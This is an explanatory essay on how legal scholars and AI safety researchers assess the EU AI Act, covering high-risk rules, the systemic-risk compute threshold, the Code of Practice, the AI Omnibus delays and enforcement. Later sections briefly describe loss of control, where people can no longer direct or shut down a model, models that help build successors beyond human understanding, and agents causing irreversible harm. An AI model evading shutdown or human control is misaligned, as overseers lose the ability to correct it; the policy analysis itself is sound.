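# How legal scholars and AI safety researchers assess the EU AI Act

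## What the AI Act requires and which parts now apply

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. Legal scholars and AI safety researchers are divided on whether a law modelled on product-safety rules can protect people's rights, whether it meaningfully lowers the risk of catastrophe from the most capable AI models, and whether companies and governments outside Europe will end up following it. The answers depend partly on the detail of the text and partly on timing, since the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

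### Rules for uses and rules for models

The Act regulates AI systems according to what people use them for. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many different products.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk for uses of AI. The first covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of the internet for facial images, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second covers high-risk systems, which can be sold if they meet detailed requirements. A system can be high-risk because its use is on a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring and policing, or because it is part of a product that EU law already regulates, as with AI in robot-assisted surgery. The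 third level carries only transparency duties. People must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot that it is a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. The fourth level covers everything else, which is most AI, and the Act sets no rules for it.

The Act's rules for AI systems are older than its rules for general-purpose models, which were not in the Commission's draft of April 2021. According to the information service European Sources Online, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. The two reached a deal that December. ChatGPT became a mass product during the talks, and the negotiators added a chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, describes the Act as regulating systems by the risks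 they pose and models by their capabilities.

### The product-safety procedure: a hiring tool

Suppose a software company sells a supermarket chain a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The software company is the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the supermarket chain is the deployer, which uses it professionally. The Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system, so the provider must follow a procedure that EU law has long used for goods such as toys and medical devices.

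The provider of a high-risk AI system must run a risk-management process, use training and test data that meet quality criteria, write technical documentation, allow for human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements are worded generally. The Act doesn't specify, for instance, how much the system's error rates may differ between men and women.

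That kind of detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers do not have to follow them, but those that do gain a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it does not. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, appeared only in October 2026. The European Parliament briefing lists the rest as still under development, so a maker of hiring software does not yet have a harmonised standard to follow on bias in its data.

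The next step is the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of hiring tools perform this assessment themselves, under a procedure called internal control, as do providers of systems for every other use on the sensitive list except biometrics. A provider of biometric systems may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them; otherwise a notified body, usually a private certification firm, must examine its quality management and technical documentation. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to hiring tools, after considering how well internal control works and whether enough notified bodies exist. Legal scholars have criticised both the self-assessment and the reliance on standards.

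If the check succeeds, the provider attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. The mark is the provider's own indication that the system conforms. A hiring tool receives it without approval from any public authority.

Once the tool is on the market, a national market surveillance authority can demand documents, investigate, and order the provider to withdraw it. The provider must monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents, including breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. If the provider makes a substantial change that it had not planned for in the first assessment, it must repeat the assessment. Equality bodies and similar institutions can obtain the documentation through the authority, and a rejected applicant can lodge a complaint.

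A provider can also exit the process before the first step if it concludes that its system, though in a listed field, poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must then document that assessment, which authorities can ask to see, and register the system in an EU database.

### Systemic risk and the computing threshold

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and maintain a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have further duties.

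Everything in the second tier depends on the term "systemic risk". Under the legal definition, point 65 on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. The risk of a model helping someone start an epidemic would plainly fit. The risk of a model carrying the same discriminatory pattern into thousands of products arguably would too, provided the pattern stems from what only the most capable models can do. The term therefore includes "catastrophic risk" but is considerably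 broader.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the bar rises as the technology improves. To make this standard workable, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations), according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. This threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it, which it must do when the state of the art requires it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. A question-and-answer page by the Commission lists as criteria the model's evaluated capabilities, number of users, scalability and access to tools.

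It has been unclear from the start how many companies this covers. In *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief for the think tank Interface, Prović and Soder (2025) counted about 33 models above the threshold in July 2025. The experts who drafted the Code of Practice had expected the strictest rules to apply to between 5 and 15 providers. Prović and Soder see the gap as a sign that the threshold is too blunt, but it may be smaller than it looks, because the first figure counts models rather than providers and one provider can have several models. Prović works at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, though the views in the brief are the authors' own.

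*Article 55* lists the extra duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they arise from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
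- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The article does not specify which tests are adequate or how much risk is acceptable.

### What the Code of Practice can and cannot do

Standards would normally fill that gap, but they take years to write, so the Act provides for a code of practice in the meantime. Thirteen scientists led the drafting over eleven months, with contributions from more than 1,000 participants. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, about two months late and three weeks before the duties for AI models began. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

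Providers must meet the duties behind the Code whether or not they sign it. Under Article 55, they may rely on a code to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists, and a provider that uses neither must show the Commission some other adequate means of complying. Prović and Soder expected the alternatives to attract closer scrutiny, which would make the Code the practical route for most companies.

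A signatory of the Code still has weaker legal protection than a company that follows a harmonised standard. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and states that they give no presumption of conformity. It also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code by an implementing act; the Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the Code is adequate. The Code is a stopgap until there are harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any.

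### The timetable after the AI Omnibus

That amending law, known as the AI Omnibus, also changed when the Act's rules apply. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. Its recitals give administrative reasons for the delay: the standards and national authorities were not ready on time, and compliance was more burdensome than expected.

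| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions; a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the Commission's enforcement powers over model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking by generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
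| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models released before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The Future of Privacy Forum, in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, calls the Omnibus a targeted intervention that left the core obligations alone. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also sees little change beyond the dates but criticizes this because Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that Brussels only gave itself more time.

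Both readings describe the requirements fairly, since they remain nearly intact. However, the Omnibus removed AI in machinery from the Act's direct scope, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery law by August 2028. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether AI inside a regulated product counts as high-risk.

The delay also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system lawfully on the market before the new start date is exempt for as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 can stay on sale to private employers indefinitely without meeting the requirements, whereas under the original timetable it would have had to meet them from its first day. Vendors update software constantly,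 so much will depend on which changes authorities consider significant.

The new dates are fixed and apply even if the standards are not ready, although the recitals say that the Commission should have its supporting measures ready in good time. If the standards are late again, companies and legislators will face the same problem in late 2027 that led to the Omnibus.

### Who enforces the Act

Only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, supervises general-purpose models. Providers' duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Gao Ya (高雅, 2026) lists the enforcement powers in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The AI Office can demand documents and information, evaluate a model and require access to it for that purpose, order corrective measures up to taking the model off the market, and impose fines.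 Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Omnibus moved some of this work to the AI Office in Brussels. The Office now has sole charge of systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or a firm in the same group, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. For example, it would supervise a hiring tool that OpenAI built on its own model and sold, but a national authority would supervise the same tool if an unrelated company built it on that model. National authorities supervise AI in several fields regardless, including critical infrastructure, the courts and regulated products.

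For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can accept a company's binding commitments instead of issuing a finding against that company. It can also impose recurring penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on companies that do not cooperate.

National enforcement is further behind. Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of their required single point of contact. The postponement gives the others until December 2027 to prepare for the high-risk rules, but national authorities also enforce the prohibitions and transparency duties, which already apply.

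## Legal scholars on using product-safety law to protect rights

Later legal critics of the Act build on a paper about the Commission's draft. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) welcomed stricter rules for riskier uses and the public database of high-risk systems, but objected to the legal method. They traced much of the draft's wording to a 2008 EU decision that serves as a template for laws on products such as toys and lifts, and they doubted that this kind of law could protect people whom software manipulates, scores or rejects. During about three years of negotiation, legislators fixed some of the problems the paper identified, left others and added a new one.

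### The ban on manipulation

The draft Act prohibited AI systems that used subliminal techniques, or exploited a group's age or disability, "in order to" distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the ban would cover little because it required both intent and harm. Intent is hard to show because a vendor can sell a general system for the customer to configure, and few vendors would admit that they meant it to manipulate anyone. Harm can also be hard to prove, since a recommendation feed can wear a person down over months without any single serious event. The Commission's own example of a banned system was an inaudible sound that keeps lorry drivers at the wheel longer than is safe, which they thought bordered on the fantastical. They added that EU consumer law already prohibited much of what the ban would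 cover.

The adopted text, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), largely meets the objection about intent. Article 5 now covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those built to do so, although it still refers to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The changes to the harm requirement are mixed. The Act drops the words "physical or psychological", so financial loss can count, and a recital mentions harm that accumulates over time. But the harm must now be "significant", a word the draft did not contain. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had pointed to Canadian privacy law, which relies on what a reasonable person would consider appropriate and requires no proof of harm. The legislators did not adopt this approach.

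### Private standards bodies and the delay

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called CEN and CENELEC, two private standards bodies that the draft never named, "arguably the most important actors" in it. A company may in theory interpret the law's general requirements for itself, but following a harmonised standard is cheaper and legally safer, so in practice companies follow the standard.

This arrangement causes little trouble for toys such as trampolines and children's chemistry sets, which each have their own European standard. Standards for AI would have to define fair treatment, and the two scholars saw few participants in the process who could represent the people affected. Consumer groups lack the money and experience to take part, the European Parliament has no binding veto over the result, and a copy of a standard usually costs a few hundred euros. The scholars also saw a constitutional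 risk, because EU case law limits how much rule-making the Commission may delegate to private bodies, and standards about fundamental rights would invite a challenge.

In *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, Wachter (2024) found the same arrangement in the final law. Wachter reports that industry representatives make up most of the working groups and that civil society groups have only observer status, without a vote. Under Article 40, the standards bodies must now seek a balanced representation of interests. This is a concession on who takes part, but the standards bodies still make the rules.

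The Commission had expected the standards in 2024 or 2025, but the first one appeared 18 months late. By then, legislators had changed the law's timetable to accommodate the delay. In March 2026, Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a position that delayed the high-risk rules so that standards and guidance would be ready, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament gave much the same reason for its deal with the Council in May.

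Late standards were only one of the official reasons for the postponement, and some campaigners suspect that companies contributed to the delay. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) cites an interview with Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil-liberties group, who linked the delays to companies and found it "hypocritical" to cause them and then demand that the whole debate reopen. Even so, the prediction about standards held up well, because missing standards would have been a much weaker argument for postponement if companies could realistically have worked from the Act's own text.

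### Self-assessment and the new exit

The draft Act devoted pages to notified bodies, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found "almost no situations" in which a provider would need one. Product-safety law assumes that the manufacturer knows the product best and should check it. Under EU medicines law, by contrast, a public authority assesses a drug before anyone may sell it.

The legislators ignored this criticism. Article 43 keeps self-assessment as the rule, and even providers of biometric systems can avoid outside assessment by fully applying harmonised standards. The Commission hoped to have those standards before the law applied, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that if it did, notified bodies created for the Act might never be needed. The delay makes that less certain. If there are no standards for biometric systems by December 2027, and the Commission has not issued a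 substitute, providers of those systems will need outside assessment.

Wachter objects that companies help write the standards and then certify their own compliance. Wachter also states that the binding text offers no route to mandatory outside assessment, but overlooks the European Commission's power to extend such assessment to the other sensitive uses.

Wachter's stronger point concerns Article 6(3), which lets providers opt out of the high-risk category if they conclude that their system poses no significant risk. The 2021 draft had no such clause, so every system in a listed use was high-risk. Now a provider can opt out if, for example, the system performs "a narrow procedural task" or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider decides this alone, can start selling the system immediately, and does not have to publish its reasoning. Parliament's legal office criticised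 the idea during the negotiations.

The one firm limit on this exemption is that a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. A program that ranks applicants by their CVs profiles them, so it cannot use the exemption. A program that only converts CVs into a common format probably can, which seems reasonable. Tools in between, such as one that summarises each CV for a recruiter, will be harder to classify, and the provider makes the first decision.

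### Complaints, impact assessments and staff

The draft Act gave people harmed by an AI system no right to sue under it or to complain to an authority. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought this would badly weaken enforcement, because complaints had led to important EU case law against powerful technology firms. In *The Law of AI*, a review of their paper for the online journal Jotwell, Margot Kaminski (2021) found the omission "more shocking" than they did and wondered whether other EU laws might fill the gap.

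Parliament secured new rights for individuals. Article 85 allows anyone with grounds to suspect a breach to complain to the market surveillance authority. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a listed high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. Consumer organisations can also bring collective actions over breaches. Wachter, who criticises most of the law, calls the new individual rights "a great step".

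Legislators partly met the criticism that the AI Act lacked rights for affected people by adding rights to complain and to receive an explanation. These are weaker than the rights in EU data-protection law, where a complainant can take the authority to court. Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority must take a complaint into account but does not owe the complainant a decision. A rejected job applicant, for example, can learn what part the hiring tool played and may prompt an inquiry, but the authority chooses whether to act.

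They also added a duty for some deployers, which the draft had left almost free of obligations. Article 27 requires these deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use, setting out whom the system may harm and how. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, banks that score credit, and insurers that price life and health cover. A state school that grades exams with AI must therefore do an assessment, but a supermarket that uses a hiring tool need not. Wachter criticises these gaps and raises a doctrinal doubt, since fundamental rights in principle bind the state, not private companies. The duty does not apply yet, so it is too early to judge the assessments. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission published a draft template in November and is collecting comments until 15 January 2027.

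The Commission's impact assessment estimated that all enforcement would require 1 to 25 extra full-time staff per member state. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also called this "dangerously optimistic", since authorities would have to look for deepfakes on social networks and examine welfare algorithms, and they noted that the larger data-protection authorities employ hundreds of people. The final law requires independent authorities with adequate resources and staff who understand fundamental rights, but it sets no minimum number. Many member states are late in setting up their authorities, so there is no sign yet that the Commission's estimate was too low or that governments will exceed it.

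### Whether the Act deregulates

The paper argues in four steps that the AI Act, despite its many requirements, could leave AI less regulated than before.

1. The EU adopted the Act under its power to harmonise the internal market. Where an EU law harmonises a field completely, member states may not add stricter rules and must admit every product that complies.
2. The scope of the law defines that field, and the scope can be wider than the law's duties. The draft covered the marketing and use of all AI systems, under a definition broad enough to include software based on ordinary logic or statistics.
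3. The draft's duties fell on a small part of this field, mainly high-risk systems.
4. For all other AI systems, therefore, the EU would require almost nothing and member states could no longer require anything either.

A country could then be unable to limit the carbon footprint of AI products or require them to be accessible to disabled people. France might have to set aside its transparency rules for public-sector algorithms. Product-safety laws do not normally create this problem, because they seldom harmonise areas where they impose no requirements.

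Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius were confident that the draft AI Act would override national rules on selling AI, but much less confident that it would override national rules on using it. In a case on tobacco packaging, the EU's Court of Justice left room for national rules by reading the EU law as harmonising only some aspects of its subject. But that law expressly covered "certain aspects" of packaging, and the draft Act had no such wording. Even if the Act did not override national restrictions on use, companies could challenge them as barriers to trade.

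The final law partly addresses the argument. Article 2(11) allows member states to keep or adopt rules that protect workers better when employers use AI, so a government could forbid supermarkets from rejecting applicants based on a hiring tool's recommendation. Article 5 also allows stricter national laws on remote biometric identification. Outside these exceptions, the Act keeps its broad scope and a recital against national restrictions that it does not explicitly authorise. Wachter lists pricing algorithms among the risky uses missing from the high-risk list. A member state that wanted to regulate them would have no exception to rely on, and a company could argue that the legislators would have written one if they had wanted to allow such rules.

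"Deregulation" is still a strong word for this, because EU data-protection and consumer law continue to apply to pricing algorithms. Member states may have lost some freedom to add rules specific to AI, and only the Court of Justice can settle how much.

### The case for the method and the complaints of firms

Defenders of the product-safety method can point out that European companies and authorities have used it for decades. General requirements can cover both a CV-ranking program and a cancer detector, and standards bodies can revise the details as the technology changes, without a new law. Self-assessment costs less than a licence. A public authority that had to approve every high-risk system in advance would need far more staff than any government has offered.

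In September and October 2025, Hacker and colleagues conducted 15 interviews and held a workshop with companies and civil society groups, and found broad support for the Act's aims. The software company SAP preferred one European law to 27 national ones. Maria Zerhusen of Empion, a company whose AI systems are used in recruitment, described the requirements as "by no means unfeasible" and said that good engineers would document and test their systems anyway.

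The companies disliked doing the same work twice. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with existing German rules on risk management in banks. The head of compliance at Tiplu, which makes medical software, saw human oversight as the only really new requirement. Another medical company feared that overworked notified bodies would have to review the same device twice. Smaller firms worried most about the cost, and some companies were putting off compliance until there was somebody to enforce the Act. The German AI Association supported the study, and the researchers chose participants for variety, so the interviews do not show how common these complaints are.

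Hacker and colleagues conclude that AI rules for regulated products belong in the laws for each sector. The AI Omnibus did this for machinery, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* gives overlap between the two sets of rules as the reason. They also propose a separate law on AI in employment. The two proposals are consistent because banks and makers of medical devices already answer to a regulator that knows their business, so the Act mostly duplicates existing rules for them. Hiring software has no such regulator, and the scholars' complaints about self-assessment and weak remedies are strongest there.

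### Whether anyone can test for harm to rights

An engineer can measure how much weight a trampoline holds by loading it until it breaks. If discrimination or loss of privacy can be measured in a similar way, the faults that critics find in the Act are mostly problems of drafting and staffing, which legislators can fix. If not, better standards will not help much.

Wachter is doubtful because Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for bias but does not define bias, give a way to measure it or set an acceptable level. Choosing a measure is a moral and legal decision. In earlier work, Wachter and colleagues found that 13 of 20 popular fairness tests fell short of European and British non-discrimination law, partly because most of these tests come from the United States, where the law is different. Some tests can also lead developers to equalise groups by making results worse for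 everybody, which in medicine could mean missing more cancers. Wachter does not expect the standards bodies to resolve these questions and would prefer a rule that presumes bias until the provider proves otherwise.

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) argue that the value of a fundamental right can be measured in a limited way, once the law settles what each part of this definition means. They are more hopeful than some scholars, who regard measuring that value as a contradiction in terms.

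The probability of harm depends on whether one counts a single application or a year of them. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects one applicant in 10,000 because of their sex, the risk for a single application looks negligible. Over 50,000 applications a year, the chance that the tool wrongly rejects at least one person for this reason is above 99%, if the errors are independent. Both figures are correct, and a provider that may choose between them will prefer the lower one.

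The severity of harm is harder to measure, because rights have no common unit. The Commission's impact assessment accepted that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money. Courts do sometimes put a monetary value on a violation, as when an EU court awarded one person €400 for an unlawful transfer of personal data. For most rights, Gasiola and colleagues recommend ranking harms by seriousness, as courts already do when they weigh one right against another.

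The obvious way to combine the two is to multiply the probability of each possible harm by its severity and add up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E stands for a possible harm, P(E) for its probability and s(E) for its severity. This formula can give a grave harm a low score if it is rare enough, but Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act puts severity first. With some exceptions, it bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, regardless of how likely harm is in a given case. The high-risk list likewise covers uses where the harm would be serious. Probability matters only afterwards, when a provider tries to leave the category under Article 6(3).

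They also warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose the method that gives the lowest estimate of risk. A provider that collects little data will observe no harm and can then estimate its probability at zero. Gasiola and colleagues say that the Commission has not published a specific method for calculating risk, and they regard the choice of method as political.

Their approach works better for sorting systems into categories than for testing a particular product. A ranking can support the judgement that hiring tools deserve more scrutiny than spam filters, but it does not give the maker of a hiring tool a limit for how far selection rates for men and women may differ. Under the Act, it is first up to CEN and CENELEC to choose that limit, and the provider must choose it if they leave it open.

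## Whether the Act reduces catastrophic risk from advanced AI

Measuring risk is even harder for the most capable models, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their likelihood. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice describes how. Supporters think the chapter makes a catastrophe less likely. Many AI safety researchers approve of its aims but think it leaves too much out, and some scholars and politicians think it concentrates on the wrong risks, or on too few.

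### From listing risks to releasing a model

Suppose a provider has trained a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, describes what the provider should do under the chapter before releasing the model in the EU or significantly updating it.

1. **Identify the risks.** Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. The provider must also look for other systemic risks, and consider the model's tendencies and access to tools as well as its abilities. It then writes scenarios, such as a criminal group using the model to paralyse hospitals.
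2. **Analyse them.** The provider collects evidence from research, past incidents and experts, and tests the model. Some tests compare how well people do a task with and without its help. The provider then estimates how probable and how severe each harm is.
3. **Compare the estimates with limits set in advance.** The limits must be measurable and refer to capabilities, for example the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help.
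4. **Decide.** If every risk is acceptable, the provider may release the model. If not, it adds safeguards, such as restricting who can use the model, and repeats the analysis.
5. **Document and monitor.** The provider justifies its decision in a report on the model, watches how people use it, and reports serious incidents.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) adds that signatories will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

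### What the chapter adds to company promises

Before the Code, companies chose which dangers to test for. Henry Papadatos, who had commented on the drafts, pointed out in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that no company's safety policy fully covered all four risks the Code requires them to address. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. Companies also tended to measure what a model could do without estimating how likely it was to cause harm. CSET sees another benefit in setting the limits in advance, because a provider then can't relax them as a launch date approaches.

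But the provider still chooses the limits, whereas in aviation the regulator sets them. The US authority accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Papadatos wants regulators to set such limits for AI eventually but thinks the science isn't mature enough yet. Until then, a provider with a high tolerance for risk can follow every step and still release a model that a more cautious company would hold back.

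The two assessments differ on how much the public will learn from the safety reports. AI Frontiers lists published summaries of the reports among the Code's advances. CSET notes that providers must publish these summaries only if the model could pose more risk than those already on the market, and only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Both assessments predicted that a presumption of conformity would persuade companies to sign the Code. The Code does not provide one, so the incentive to sign is weaker than they assumed.

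### Which models the threshold catches

The safety duties normally start at 10^25 training operations, and a provider can estimate its position before training begins. For a typical language model:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to correct the model. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the Act's threshold of 10^25. With the same data, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold.

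Training compute is a rough guide to the abilities of a language model and a poor one for specialised models. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examined ESM3, a model that designs proteins. They put its training at 1.07 × 10^24 operations, about a ninth of the 10^25 threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. They divided the path to a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier.

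The Act's criteria for designating models below the threshold mention biological sequences, but a model must first count as general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines normally require more than 10^23 training operations and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins, so it does not meet the second requirement, however dangerous it may be. Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to designate ESM3 under a broader reading of "general-purpose" and to revise the guidelines, which would not require a new law.

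They attribute their compute figure to the smallest version of ESM3, which anyone can download, but the 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens they report give only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations under the formula. That version would fail the compute test for general-purpose models as well as the language test, so dropping the language test might not be enough to cover it. They acknowledge that their risk ratings are subjective, and other researchers doubt that today's biological tools add much to the real danger.

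### Internal deployment

A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, or never release it. Safety researchers worry especially about models that help build their successors, because people could lose the ability to understand or control those successors. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Yet AI Frontiers interprets the Act as covering only models on the EU market, which would leave out a model that a company keeps for its own research.

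Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, finds four ways to argue that the Act does apply:

- A company puts an AI system "into service" when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU.
- Placing a system on the EU market may include using it in the provider's own business. The Commission's guidelines give a model used for internal processes as an example of placing on the market.
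- The Act covers deployers located in the EU, which could include a foreign company's European staff.
- It also covers foreign companies when people in the EU use a system's output, such as research results that a Californian laboratory sends to its office in Paris.

The main obstacle is that Article 55 applies to models, and the Act covers a model only once its provider places it on the market. Pistillo answers that companies rarely use a model on its own. They connect it to tools and give it permissions, which makes it part of a system. Under Recital 97, a model counts as on the market once its provider has built it into a system that is in service.

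Two exemptions also limit the Act's coverage of AI that companies use internally. One covers AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, interprets this exemption narrowly. A model that simulates how a fruit fly moves would qualify, but one that helps to develop products would not. The other exemption covers research and testing before a system enters service. Pistillo interprets service as beginning when the company's own staff start using the system.

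The argument is plausible, but it relies on a recital, and recitals help to interpret EU law but do not create duties. Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes, provided they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo accepts that the question is open. California's SB 53, by contrast, explicitly covers internal use. The gap matters less for models that a company plans to release in the EU, because the Code requires signatories to assess risks throughout development and continue only if those risks are acceptable. It matters most for a model that only researchers outside Europe use.

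### Agents

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, for example by writing and running code. It combines a model with tools and permissions, and often a company other than the model's developer assembles it. The safety chapter covers only models. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that the Act applies to agents in principle but assumes that software's risks stay fairly stable after release and that companies' roles are easy to separate.

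Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, point out that only model providers must address misuse, while companies that build agents have just general cybersecurity duties. A model provider must consider how others may foreseeably turn its model into an agent, but has not been told how far ahead to look. The rules for high-risk systems require a stop button, which is little help after an agent has completed an irreversible transaction. Several agents can also cause harm together even when no single output looks dangerous. The Code acknowledges this risk but gives no guidance on how to reduce it.

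These objections are stronger against the rules for systems than against the Code. Gardhouse and colleagues credit the Code with extensive measures against misuse, and the Code already directs providers to consider tools and interaction with other models. The AI Office could supply much of what is missing through guidance, without new legislation.

### Rights, accumulated harm and false confidence

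In March 2025, current and former members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, to object that a draft of the Code made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states in the talks, also signed. The signatories said the negotiators had never intended this, and they feared the consequences if a leading provider adopted extreme political positions or made it easier to manipulate elections. They argued that the drafters had confused which providers have extra duties with which risks those providers must assess. A model's capabilities help determine whether its provider has extra duties, but the provider must then assess every kind of systemic risk, including risks to rights.

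The final Code only partly addresses rights. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) explain in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that providers must consider rights when they look for further systemic risks, but rights are not on the compulsory list. A provider can still conclude that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk and assess it no further.

Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards share the concern of the signatories, politicians who had negotiated the Act, but trace much of the problem to the Act itself. Its definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so it seems to exclude discrimination and invented facts, which older, smaller models also produce. The three scholars looked for a broader reading but found it very difficult to defend.

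The scholars' wider objection is that the Act looks for danger inside single models. In finance, where the idea of systemic risk took shape, a crisis spreads because institutions depend on each other. They describe four ways in which AI could cause something similar:

- one widely used model fails;
- several models fail in the same way at once;
- a large platform amplifies a model's errors;
- institutions such as courts, police forces or banks come to depend on a model.

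A search engine could show millions of people AI summaries with the same medical error, even if its model is not advanced. Most readers may come to no harm, but the error spreads and can enter the training data of later models. Under the Act's definition, a model could also lose its systemic-risk status when competitors release better ones, even if just as many people depend on it.

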